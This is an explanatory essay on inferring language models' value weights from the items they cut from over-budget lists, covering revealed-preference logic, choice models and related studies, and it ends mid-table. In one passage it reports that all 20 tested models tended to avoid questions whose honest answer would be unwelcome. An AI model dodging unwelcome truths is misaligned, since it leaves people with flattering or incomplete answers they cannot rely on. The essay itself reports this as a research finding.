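# How language models choose what to cut under a budget, and whether their value weights match people's

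## What a cut reveals about value

A budget constraint limits the total cost of what a chooser can keep. When households, firms and governments want things that cost more than their budgets allow, they have to drop some of them. Part of this work now goes to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model that helps with an over-budget list has to leave something out, and its omissions are evidence of how much weight it puts on each item.

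Economists have inferred people's values from their purchases in much the same way since the 1930s. For a language model, the questions are which weights best explain its cuts and whether people facing the same list would show similar ones. No published study seems to have given the same over-budget lists, in several wordings, to both models and people. In related studies, models divide a public budget by percentages, pick public projects under a spending cap, or choose between two priced options. Applying those results to cuts requires some care.

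### The community centre

In a cut task, a model chooses which items to drop from a list so that the rest fits a budget. Suppose a community centre has $70,000 to spend and wants five things that cost $100,000 in total: a wheelchair ramp for $30,000, a safety inspection for $20,000, books for $25,000, an event for $15,000 and a garden for $10,000. The manager gives a model the list and asks which items to drop. The model drops the ramp, and the other four items cost exactly $70,000.

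The ramp's price is 30. Its opportunity cost is the value of what the centre would have to give up in order to have it, and that depends on the rest of the list. To keep the ramp, the centre must free at least 30 by dropping other things. If the model was looking for the best set it could afford, its cut supports these comparisons:

| Drop this and keep the ramp | Money freed | Enough? | What follows from the cut |
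|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and garden | 30 | Yes | The ramp is worth no more than these two together |
| Inspection and event | 35 | Yes | The same, for this pair |
| Books and garden | 35 | Yes | The same, for this pair |
| Books and event | 40 | Yes | The same, for this pair |
| Inspection and books | 45 | Yes | The same, for this pair |
| Event and garden | 25 | No | Nothing |
| Inspection alone | 20 | No | Nothing |

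A model may cut the ramp even if it values access more than safety. Suppose it values the ramp at 10, the inspection at 9, the books at 8, the event at 4 and the garden at 3. With a budget of 70, dropping the ramp is still the best choice because it loses 10 points of value, while the next-best option, dropping the books and the garden, loses 11. With a budget of 75, the model could keep the ramp by dropping the event and the garden, which loses only 7. But if the ramp were worth 1 instead of 10, the model would make the same cut at 70. A single cut therefore can't show whether a model values the ramp most or barely values it, so researchers change prices and budgets to learn more.

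We can conclude more firmly, on the same assumptions, that at least one of the inspection and the garden gives as much value per dollar as the ramp, or more. The two together cost exactly what the ramp costs, so if the ramp gave more value per dollar than each of them, swapping it in for the pair would have improved the result.

The numbers in this example are value weights, assigned to the items to explain the choices as well as possible. They have meaning only relative to one another, since doubling all five would leave every cut unchanged. The same limit applies to the statistical versions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how heavily models weigh different medical errors. It reports only ratios, such as the weight of a missed illness relative to a false alarm, because the choices do not determine the absolute scale.

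This argument is a case of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. *The Combinatorial World (of Auctions) According to GARP* (Boodaghians and Vetta, 2015) sets out the general form. A buyer faces prices *p* and picks the bundle *x*. If another bundle *y* would have cost no more, so that *p·y* ≤ *p·x*, the buyer has revealed that *x* is at least as good as *y*. If *y* would have cost strictly less, standard theory concludes that *x* is strictly better. This stronger conclusion assumes that a slightly better bundle always lies close by, so a sensible buyer never leaves money unspent. The assumption fails when items can only be bought whole. If the centre dropped the books and the event, it would have 10 left, which could buy only the garden, and it already has that. For cut tasks, it is therefore safer to conclude only that *x* is at least as good as *y*. Choices made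 under several budgets can also be tested against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to see whether one stable ranking could explain them all.

### What the inference takes for granted

The table treats a group's value as the sum of its items' values, but real items affect each other's value. A visitor in a wheelchair who cannot get through the door gets nothing from the event or the books, so the ramp raises the value of both. When values don't simply add up, the cut shows only that the four remaining items together are at least as good as any other affordable combination, not that the ramp is worth no more than the inspection plus the garden.

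A cut shows what the model values only if the model also understood the costs. If it added wrongly and concluded that only cutting the ramp could bring the list down to 70, the cut is evidence about its arithmetic. The cut may also depend on beliefs about things the list doesn't mention, such as whether the law requires the inspection or whether a disability charity would pay for the ramp. Yamin and colleagues had this problem in their medical cases, where the same diagnosis fits very different attitudes to error depending on how likely the model thinks the illness is. They asked for the probability in a separate query and included the answer in the estimate. A cut task alone doesn't collect information about the model's beliefs.

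Inferring value from a cut also assumes that the model was looking for the best set of items. In the example, the ramp is first on the list, is the most expensive item, and is the only one whose removal alone brings the total within budget. A model that always dropped the first item, the most expensive item, or as few items as possible would therefore cut it, whatever value the model placed on the ramp.

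A model's choices can depend on the order of the options as well as their value. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of hotel rooms that differed in price and six amenities. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, took the first room every time. The larger models weighed the amenities in a way that made economic sense, but order still affected their choices slightly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can reason well and still make choices that reveal no stable preference.

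Finally, inferring value from a cut requires knowing which person or purpose the cut is meant to serve. Wheelchair users, parents of small children and keen gardeners would each cut the centre's list differently, and someone has to decide how to combine their wishes. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) describes a case in which two people rate five options. One person gives option C a 1 and the other gives it a 9, while both give option D a 4. When the user left the decision to the model, Qwen 3.6 Plus chose C, which has the highest total, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose D, which leaves the less satisfied person best off. Both choices are reasonable, but an analyst who read either as the model's own valuation of the options would be measuring a rule about fairness instead. The models typically recommended one option without first asking the user which rule to apply.

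### Stated and implicit values

Asking a model what it values is simpler than studying what it cuts, but the answer gives its stated values, not the implicit values an observer infers from its choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) takes this distinction from economics, where what people say they prefer often differs from what they do.

Models' stated values also differ from the values their choices reveal. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two models to rank sixteen values in the abstract, then gave them dilemmas in which those values conflicted. The rank correlation between the two orderings (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated, −1 for reversed) was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked, but it came first in their choices.

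Yamin and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They asked each model for the error costs it would use in a diagnosis, then checked how often those stated costs predicted its actual decisions. For GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, the stated costs predicted between 24% and 28% of decisions, while costs inferred from the model's decisions predicted 82%. Some of that lead is expected, because the researchers fitted the inferred costs to those same decisions. The gap also varies a great deal between models. For Llama 4 Scout, the stated costs predicted 60% of decisions and the inferred costs 61%.

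The size of the measured split depends partly on which answers the researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of abstract values and dilemmas with 24 models. It varied whether the questions were forced choices, which permit only the listed options, with no refusal and no "equal". Letting models answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, while keeping the dilemmas forced, raised agreement sharply; for Llama 3.1 405B the correlation went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, many models gave them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A cut task is a forced choice, since answering "it depends" does not bring a list down to 70. It will produce a ranking even from a model with weak preferences, and the ranking alone does not show how weak they are.

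None of these three experiments involved a budget. They give enough reason to observe what a model cuts rather than rely on its description of its priorities, but they provide little evidence of how much the two would differ on a list with prices.

### Choosing for a user and choosing for oneself

A model that cuts the ramp from a budget on a manager's behalf may be acting on its guess about what the manager wants, just as a travel agent who hates flying still books flights for clients. The weights that fit the model's cuts describe that guess at least as much as any values of its own.

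The hotel experiment shows how much information about the user can change a model's value weights. Reusens and colleagues told each model that the user relied on it to make all their decisions. They then estimated willingness to pay, a value weight expressed in money, as the extra price at which the chooser is indifferent between having a feature and going without it. With no information about the user, GPT-4o's choices implied a willingness to pay of HK$1,349 for access to the hotel's club. This fell to HK$160 when the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, and rose to HK$12,730 when the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything.

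That last number should not be taken literally, because no two rooms in the experiment differed by more than HK$1,600. It shows little more than that price had almost stopped affecting the model's choices. Much of the swing also comes from the model following instructions, as a user would hope. But any description of GPT-4o's value for club access is incomplete unless it includes whom the model was choosing for.

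To study models' own preferences, if they have any, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models a choice between two tasks and made them carry out the one they picked. More capable models preferred the shorter version more strongly for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers count a choice as revealed preference only if the chooser faces its consequences, so they reject the label for Gu, Wang and Han's scenarios. The logic of affordable alternatives still applies to a cut from an imaginary community centre's list. But by the researchers' standard that cut would not qualify either, because it has no real consequences.

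Choosing on someone's behalf also raises a question of accuracy that choosing for oneself does not, because a model may weigh everything consistently and still misjudge the person. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) acknowledges that passing its audit of internal coherence does not establish that a model's answers fit the person who described the preferences.

By default, assistants often leave decisions about trade-offs to the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) used 20 scenarios in which a user faced a personal choice. When the assistant's stored notes on the user were neutral, at most 3% of answers named an option without laying out the trade-off. A request to keep it simple raised that share to between 15% and 55%, depending on the model. A cut task that accepts only a list of dropped items also pushes models to choose without laying out the trade-off.

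### Where models already make such choices

Reusens and colleagues list automated shopping and personalised travel planning among the tasks companies already use models for. In travel planning, the user sees the hotel room the model picked, but may never learn that the model gave free cancellation a high weight and cut a cheaper room as a result.

Models are used more tentatively in public budgeting, where the stakes are larger. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes early interest in using models to draft alternative budget proposals. A draft can matter even if officials treat it only as advice. The paper cites experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people talked with a politically slanted model and then divided money among four areas of government. Their allocations moved towards the model's slant, whatever their own politics.

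In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, went further than drafting and ended more than $100 million of humanities grants. RSN's *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, a reprint of a Washington Post story from May 2026, reports that the group used ChatGPT to decide which grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), without telling it how the group defined the term. One of the cancelled grants was $349,000 to replace a museum's heating and ventilation system (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*). ChatGPT sorted the grants by topic and did not weigh them against a sum of money, so this was not a cut task. But it does show that the assumption of a known purpose can fail in a hurried office, and nobody could sensibly infer a value for museum ventilation from the result.

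Anyone who relies on a model's cuts will want to know whether different wording would have changed them. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by wording or layout when the costs, items and outcomes stay the same. They will also want to compare the cuts with a human reference, which is a set of human choices, published estimates or real budgets. The reference need not be a standard of correctness. Reusens and colleagues compared their figures with estimates from an earlier study of hotel guests only to give them a familiar scale, and a real budget may reflect old commitments that nobody would make today.

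## Setting up the budget task

Before collecting any cuts, a researcher has to decide how to present the list, what the items cost and what counts as an answer. These decisions determine what the researcher can learn from the cuts. Some also change which item a model should drop, even when its values stay the same.

### Whole items and divisible items

The community centre can't use half a ramp, but it can buy fewer books. In the earlier example, the weights were 10 for the ramp, 9 for the inspection, 8 for the books, 4 for the event and 3 for the garden. If every item were divisible and gave value in proportion to the money spent on it, the centre would do best to fund items in order of value per dollar. With $70,000, it would fund the whole inspection, the whole ramp and four-fifths of the books. If it has to buy items whole, the best plan drops the ramp. A model with the same weights could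 therefore cut the ramp in one version of the task and fund it fully in the other.

Letting a model fund part of an item gives finer information than making it keep or cut each item whole, because the amounts show where the model thinks extra money stops being worthwhile. Whole-item cuts show only which set of items it prefers to another. Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting*, consider both versions for cities that let residents vote on local projects. They concede that funding part of a project may be unrealistic, as with renovating one floor of a library, but say that cities commonly do so.

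Funding only whole items also tends to leave some money unspent. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, give the example of a city with $100 whose voters rank three projects costing $70, $50 and $30, in that order. After funding the first, the city can put the remaining $30 towards the second, skip to the third, or carry the money into next year's budget. A cut task should specify which of these applies, because a model that expects the centre to keep any unspent money has a reason to leave some.

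### Cuts, build-ups, points and pairs

In a build-up task, the reverse of the cut task, the model starts with an empty list and adds items. A chooser with fixed value weights who never miscounts would end up with the same set in both tasks, so a difference between them points to a framing effect or to mistakes. A model that stops too early goes over budget in the cut task but leaves money unspent in the build-up task.

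Most of the human evidence comes from build-ups. In knapsack voting, each voter picks a set of projects that fits the city's budget. The name comes from the knapsack problem, the puzzle of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable contents. *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, a 2026 survey, describes each voter as solving a personal version of it. The more common ballot is K-approval, on which voters tick up to K projects and can ignore the total cost. Goel and colleagues illustrate a limitation of this ballot with a $300 budget. Suppose project A costs $300, B costs $200 and C costs $100, and A is the best single project but B and C together are better. A voter with one tick will probably choose A, and has no way to indicate that B and C would be better.

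Actual votes fit this account. Goel and colleagues compared the two ballots in four American elections and found that the winning projects were about 30% cheaper on average under knapsack voting. In Boston, the average winner's cost fell from 27% of the budget to 18%. The knapsack voters were volunteers who had already cast an official ballot, and in Boston only 7% of voters took part. Gelauff and Goel later compared pairs of ballots from the same voters across more elections and found the same effect in most of them, though a few showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Reading K-approval ticks as value weights would usually give expensive projects too much weight.

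In a third format, the chooser divides 100 points among the items. One answer gives a full set of relative weights, but these are stated values, and people find them hard to report. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) had about 1,800 people vote in one of six formats, and those who had divided points did worst at recalling simple facts about their own vote.

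In the simplest format, the chooser picks one of two packages. The hotel-room experiment worked this way, and *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offers models a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Pairs are quick to answer. In Boston, the median voter took 14 seconds to compare four pairs of projects and 70 seconds to fill in a knapsack ballot. If both packages fit the budget, the chooser doesn't have to add anything up. But each answer gives only one comparison, and the model faces only the trade-offs that the researcher selects.

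With only two options, a model can also match people without learning much about them. In one task from *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), people chose whether to split a budget 50–50 or 60–40, and GPT agents tried to reproduce their choices. In one condition where 50–50 was the existing split, the agents chose it every time, which matched 86% of the people but none of those who chose 60–40.

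### Why prices and budgets have to vary

When the ramp costs 30 (in thousands of dollars), a model will cut it whether it gives the ramp a weight of 10 or 1. If the ramp costs 20 instead, the list totals 90. To keep the ramp, the centre would then have to free 20 by dropping the inspection alone, the books alone, or both the event and the garden. A model that still cuts the ramp values it no more than each of these three options. At this lower price, a model that gives the ramp a weight of 10 drops the event and the garden, while one that gives it a weight of 1 still drops the ramp.

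Lowering the price step by step narrows the range further. In the table, the budget stays at 70 and the other four items have the same weights as in the example.

| Price of the ramp | Least costly way to keep it | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Drop the books and the garden | 11 |
| 20 | Drop the event and the garden | 7 |
| 15 | Drop the event | 4 |
| 10 | Drop the garden | 3 |

If a model cuts the ramp when it costs 20 and keeps it when it costs 15, the ramp's weight lies between 4 and 7. In a real study, researchers don't know the other weights in advance, so they have to vary the other items' prices too.

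Price changes can give misleading results if the model treats price as a sign of quality. A ramp at a third of the usual price may seem flimsy, for example. The prompt can prevent this by describing the same ramp each time and giving a neutral reason for the price, such as a grant that covers part of the cost.

Prices also shouldn't follow the items' likely value too closely. Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*, asked more than 1,200 people what they would take to a desert island. The ten items weighed 126 pounds in total, and the limit was 65. The best set, based on the average points participants gave each item, leaves out the pistol, the sunglasses and the top coat, which are also the three heaviest items. A model that kept dropping the heaviest item until the rest fitted would therefore choose the same set as one that shared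 the participants' values. Fairstein and colleagues raise a related concern that one set within the limit may simply be the obvious choice for survival.

The budget determines which part of a model's ranking its answers can reveal. With 90 to spend on the original list of 100, dropping any single item is enough, so a model that drops the garden values no other item less. With only 20, neither the ramp nor the books would fit, so the answer gives no information about how the model values them. Small changes in the budget may add no information. A budget of 72 allows the same sets as 70, while 75 allows new ones and, as in the earlier example, changes the best choice. Researchers should therefore choose budgets on either side of the points where new sets start to fit.

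### Whose money, refusals and repeats

The prompt should say whose money it is and what the owner wants from it, because both can change the value weights, as they did in the hotel experiment. Researchers can also choose how much to tell the model about what each item is worth. If they give a value for every item, the answers test only whether the model can budget. If they leave the values open, the answers also depend on the model's own judgement of what matters or its guess about the owner's.

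Allowing refusals shows which trade-offs a model avoids, but it can leave much less data. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) had models buy searches and other help to answer questions, and let them decline when they had too little evidence. On questions that had an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 59% of the time and GPT-5.4 declined 47%. If a model refuses mostly when the ramp could be cut, the remaining answers will misrepresent how it values the ramp. It is probably best to run the task with and without the option to refuse, and to report refusals for each item.

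Repeating each prompt helps show how firm a choice is, because models usually pick their words with some randomness and can make different cuts from the same list. A model that cuts the ramp 55 times in 100 is close to indifferent, while 99 cuts would show a firm choice. If the true chance of a cut is *p*, the standard error of the share observed in *n* independent repeats is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 0.5, the standard error is 29 percentage points with three repeats and 5 with a hundred.

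Researchers often reduce the randomness in a model's output to make results reproducible, but they then learn little from repeats about how close the decision was. Changing the order of the items between repeats is useful at any randomness setting, because otherwise a model that tends to drop the first item listed could appear to place a low value on that item. Each repeat should also start a new conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier answer.

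### When poor budgeting looks like low value

The clearest way to measure budgeting skill on its own is to tell the model how much every item is worth. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) did this with 24 participatory-budgeting elections, each with 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The models saw the costs and the votes, and had to choose the set of projects with the most voter support that fit within the budget.

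Damle and Faltings tried three prompting strategies. The greedy prompt told the model to keep buying the affordable project with the most support per dollar. The optimisation prompt presented the task as a knapsack problem. The hill-climbing prompt told the model to draft five small sets of projects, pool them and build its final answer from the pool. They compared the results with those of a program that applied the greedy rule correctly. In the table, a score of 1 means that the model's choices had as much voter support as the program's, and the percentage is the share of answers that had the right format and stayed within budget.

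| Prompt | LLaMA 3.1 70B | NVIDIA's version of it | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.57 (69%) | 0.55 (89%) | 0.59 (86%) |
| Optimisation | 0.65 (75%) | 0.51 (96%) | 0.90 (78%) |
| Hill climbing | 0.72 (64%) | 0.76 (97%) | 0.88 (79%) |

The votes supplied the values, so a low score here reflects poor budgeting rather than a different view of the projects. The prompt also made a large difference. Qwen's score rose from 0.59 with the greedy prompt to 0.90 with the optimisation prompt, even though the two prompts describe nearly the same steps.

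Some mistakes would badly mislead anyone trying to infer values from the answers. In one answer, LLaMA listed five projects costing about $816,000 against a budget of $500,000. According to its explanation, the list had been cut to three, which would have fitted the budget, but the final answer still had all five. In another, LLaMA chose six of 20 projects for $137,000, then stopped because the next one supposedly exceeded the budget, although $363,000 was left. Treated as a set of cuts, that answer would suggest that the other 14 projects were worthless.

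The greedy rule doesn't always find the best set, although Damle and Faltings call their program a utility-maximising oracle. At the community centre, with the original prices and a budget of 70, the rule would select the inspection, the ramp and the garden, for a total value of 22. The remaining 10 wouldn't cover the books or the event. The best set leaves out the ramp and has a value of 24. Two models with identical weights could therefore make different choices about the ramp if one uses the greedy rule and the other checks every combination.

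Damle and Faltings also removed the votes and gave models only the project descriptions and the voters' age, sex and education. Average scores barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.68. They take this as a sign that models can infer what a community wants, but it could equally mean that the models made little use of the votes when they had them.

Models also overspend when they buy things one at a time. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave models 765 tasks to solve with priced online tools and a budget of 50 per task. Without cost information, GPT-4.1 mini stayed within budget on 34.5% of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 24.7%. With prices and a running total, the shares rose to 67.2% for GPT-4.1 mini and 87.6% for GPT-5 nano.

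Staying within budget doesn't prove that a model took the budget into account. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 115 questions that it could answer only by buying a deep-research tool, at a total cost of about 322 units. It never bought the tool with a budget of 202, bought it once with 370, and bought it three times with 644. It spent little mainly because it gave up or answered early. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake on 72 easier questions that a cheap search could answer, buying deep research on 1.4% of them with the tightest budget and on 19.4% with the loosest.

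Buying tools differs from cutting a list because the model has to guess how useful each purchase will be and sometimes how many it will need. Models faced the same difficulty in *TRIAGE* (2026), where they chose which problems to attempt with a limited amount of text. When the limit on each problem was only advisory, they selected but never reached 26% of the problems. A cutting task avoids much of this uncertainty by listing every item's cost. Newer models may budget far better than these did, so each study should measure the error rate of the models it tests.

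### Checks for arithmetic failure

The most basic check is the share of answers that fit the budget. Researchers shouldn't simply discard the rest, because if a model tends to overspend when it keeps the ramp, removing those answers will make the ramp look less valued than it is. Some answers will fit by luck, as about a third of GPT-4.1 mini's did, so a version of the task without prices or a budget gives a useful baseline.

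Unspent money is harder to interpret. On the desert-island list, the best set by participants' average points weighs 51 pounds and leaves 14 of the 65 unused, because none of the remaining items fits. Whether the model could have put a dropped item back is a better test than the amount left over. Even if it could have, it may have been saving money on purpose. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that shopping agents with no instructions about values leaned towards cheap products. All the milk and headphones they chose were in the cheapest 40% of the range. Telling the model that the centre loses any unspent money removes this explanation.

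A dominated item costs more than another item on the list and is no better. The centre's list could include two quotes for the same garden, one for 10 and one for 12, with a note that the centre can use only one. A model that keeps the more expensive quote has misread the list or ignored the prices, so its other cuts deserve less trust.

Another version removes the arithmetic by showing only affordable packages. At the original prices and a budget of 70, there are six packages that leave too little money to add another item. One omits only the ramp, and the other five each keep the ramp but omit two other items. The researcher shuffles the packages and asks the model to pick one. If the model cuts the ramp from the open list but picks a package that includes it here, its first answer probably came from a miscalculation or a habit such as dropping the most expensive item.

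Longer lists have too many packages within budget to show them all, so the researcher has to show a sample, which may leave out the package the model would choose. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) accepted this risk in a survey of moral questions and listed 100 permitted answers at a time, because models often break such limits through simple arithmetic errors.

### The missing human cuts

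No experiment seems to have recorded which items people drop when asked to cut an over-budget list. Opinion surveys and newspaper games about closing a budget deficit may be closer to this task, but models don't appear to have been given the same lists.

The desert-island study is the most similar to this task, because some participants chose a set of items under a weight limit and others divided 100 points among the same items. Another 500 people did both a vote and a points task, half of them in each order, so Benadè and colleagues could check whether people's choices matched their own points. They matched most often when people ticked five items without regard to weight, and less often when people had to stay within the weight limit. People make mistakes in budget choices too, so a comparison with models should run the same checks on both. However, the participants built their sets by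 adding items, and nobody has shown that they would have made the same choices by cutting.

Some of the data for a joint comparison may already exist. Fairstein and colleagues ran 24 versions of their voting experiment on Amazon's crowdworking site, each with about 75 people and either 10 or 20 projects. Damle and Faltings used 24 elections from the same site with the same numbers of voters and projects, so they are probably the same elections. If so, both people and models have chosen from those project lists. But the people were voting for what they wanted, while the models were choosing projects to satisfy the voters.

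## Turning choices into value weights

In the community centre example, the weights were given and the cuts followed from them. A researcher has to do the reverse and infer the weights that best explain recorded choices. One method assumes that the chooser picked the best set that fit the budget, and uses only the resulting inequalities to find a range for each weight. Statistical models estimate a single number for each weight, but they also need an assumption about how choices vary. Studies of language models have mostly applied statistical models to choices between two options rather than to cuts.

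### Ranges from the cuts themselves

Let *w* be an item's weight, *p* its price and *b* the budget, and let *x* be 1 if the chooser keeps the item and 0 if not. The best affordable set solves this problem:

maximise Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, subject to Σ *pᵢxᵢ* ≤ *b*

*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes a shopper this way, with prices and a budget that change between purchases, and tries to learn from the purchases how to imitate the shopper. A cut works the same way. The set the model keeps must have a total weight at least as large as any other set within the budget. Items in both sets cancel out, so only the items that differ need to be compared.

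One cut gives only loose limits, but cuts at different budgets can close in on a weight from both sides. When the centre has 70 (in thousands of dollars) and the model drops the ramp, the ramp is worth no more than the books and the garden together. Now suppose the budget falls to 60 and the model drops the books and the event, which frees 40. Dropping the ramp and the garden would also have freed 40, so the books and the event are worth no more than the ramp and the garden. Together, the two cuts give:

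books + event − garden ≤ ramp ≤ books + garden

If other cuts had already set the weights at 8 for the books, 4 for the event and 3 for the garden, the ramp's weight would have to be between 9 and 11. The model is consistent in dropping the ramp with the larger budget and keeping it with the smaller one, because dropping the ramp alone no longer frees enough money with a budget of 60.

The researcher must first fix one weight, because setting every weight to zero would satisfy all the inequalities. Even then, many sets of weights usually fit. *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (2018), which also tries to recover shoppers' preferences from purchases under a budget, makes the same point. If the ranges of possible weights for the ramp and the inspection overlap, the cuts may not show which one the model values more.

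Inequalities also assume that the model makes no mistakes, so a few slips in arithmetic can produce a set of cuts that no weights satisfy. The researcher can then let each inequality fail by some amount and find the weights that minimize the total failure. But a model's choices can vary between repeats without any of them being a mistake. If it drops the ramp in 60 repeats out of 100, that share carries information that inequalities ignore.

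### Weights from paired choices

The Bradley–Terry model uses those shares. It gives each option a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of choosing option *i* over option *j* depends only on the difference:

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded choices most likely. Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change these chances, so again only comparisons have meaning.

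Suppose a model prefers the ramp to the inspection in 80 of 100 repeats (odds of 4 to 1), and the inspection to the garden in 90 of 100 (9 to 1). Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply, so the model should prefer the ramp to the garden by 36 to 1, or about 97% of the time. A researcher can test that prediction by repeatedly asking the model to choose between the ramp and the garden.

Tim, who published interim results on the Alignment Forum, applied the method to 43,960 chat questions that each set two values against each other. For Grok-4, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" −3.41, which implies that it would choose craft over restraint more than 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini the gap was 1.73, which implies about 85%. When Tim fitted the strengths on 90% of the data, they correctly predicted 88.1% of the remaining choices for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for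 o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. A ranking of o4-mini's values would therefore mean much less than Grok-4's, even though it would look equally clear.

Thurstone's model, which dates from 1927, starts from a different picture of the same thing. Each option's value varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chooser takes whichever option is higher at that moment. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives the general form:

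P(*i* over *j*) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below the number in brackets. If all the variances are equal, the results are usually very close to Bradley–Terry's. Separate variances allow for an option whose appeal varies widely, such as a ramp that matters a great deal in some descriptions of the centre and little in others. But they also add unknowns, and *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that Thurstone's full model has too many to estimate without further restrictions.

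*Utility Engineering* (2025) fits a Thurstonian model in rounds. After each round, it selects pairs whose estimated means are close or whose options have appeared least often, which reduces the number of questions needed. Later work used this method to estimate exchange rates between human lives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses the same kind of model and first checks that the fitted values predict more than 85% of choices left out of the fitting, a test that all 28 of its fits passed.

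Neither model includes a term for cost. If the question gives no prices, the strengths describe the language model's preferences when money doesn't matter. If it gives prices, a high strength could mean that an item is valuable or that it is cheap.

### Adding price as a feature

The logit model separates the two by building each option's value from its features, with price as one of them:

*V* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β_price × price

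For two options, the chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*V*_A − *V*_B)), which is Bradley–Terry with *V* in place of θ. For more than two options, each option's chance is e^*V* divided by the sum of e^*V* over all the options. Researchers need only a weight for each feature, instead of a separate strength for every possible hotel room.

Willingness to pay follows in one step. A feature adds β_feature to an option's value, and a price rise of *m* changes it by β_price × *m*, which is negative if the chooser prefers to pay less. The two cancel when:

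*m* = −β_feature / β_price

*logitr* (2022), which presents software for these models, describes this division as the typical procedure.

The division matters because the size of a logit weight depends on consistency as well as value. Suppose a model chooses among the centre's six affordable packages at a budget of 70, with logit weights of 10, 9, 8, 4 and 3. It drops the ramp in about 59% of repeats, and the books and the garden together in about 22%. A second model with weights twice as large has the same priorities, so the ramp is still the best thing to drop, but it follows those priorities more consistently and drops the ramp 85% of the time.

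The same thing happens in real estimates. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) fitted a logit model to 28 language models' choices between New York hotels and repeated part of the test with different prompts. When the prompt listed the price first, GPT-5.4 Mini's weights were −4.88 for price (in logarithms) and 3.37 for one point of review score. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, both weights shrank by more than a quarter, to −3.52 and 2.47. But its willingness to pay for a review point, at a nightly rate of $250, barely changed, from $173 to $176.

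Highly consistent choices may reflect very firm priorities, but they can make it impossible to estimate how large the weights are. In the community centre example, tripling the weights raises the predicted chance of dropping the ramp to about 95%. If the language model actually drops it every time, larger weights always fit better, so no set of weights fits best. Statisticians call this perfect separation. It also occurs when a single feature, such as the lower price, predicts every choice. Inequalities can still be used in these cases, and smaller price differences may produce some closer choices.

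A guest who takes a cheaper hotel room can spend the savings on anything. But if a centre making cuts loses whatever it doesn't spend, a saved dollar is useful only when it helps to keep another item. The weights then measure the ramp's value relative to the books, not its value in cash. To estimate willingness to pay, researchers would have to let the centre keep its savings or add a cash payment to the list.

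### The hotel-room experiment

Reusens and colleagues, at the University of Antwerp, took their room features from a survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. Each room had a city or harbour view, was on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor, and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 in steps of HK$400. It could also include any combination of access to the hotel club, a minibar with alcohol, a smartphone with free calls, and free cancellation. These seven features allow 480 rooms, which the researchers paired at random, using each room once, to make 240 choices.

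They gave the pairs to Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for a single letter, A or B. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 and left out the GPT-5 models because those didn't allow that setting. At that setting, the random part of the logit model mainly represents the parts of a choice that the seven features don't explain.

Before fitting, the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation, so the division has to reverse that step. For GPT-4o, the weights were 3.72 for club access and −3.12 for price. Half the rooms had club access, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and the five prices have a standard deviation of about 565.7. GPT-4o's willingness to pay for the club was therefore:

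(3.72 × 565.7) / (3.12 × 0.5) ≈ HK$1,349

The guests' willingness to pay was HK$437. Gemini's weight for the club was 9.94, much larger than GPT-4o's, but its price weight was −13.25, so its willingness to pay was only HK$849.

The table shows every value in Hong Kong dollars. The first number in each cell comes from the original room order, and the second comes from a run with A and B swapped.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
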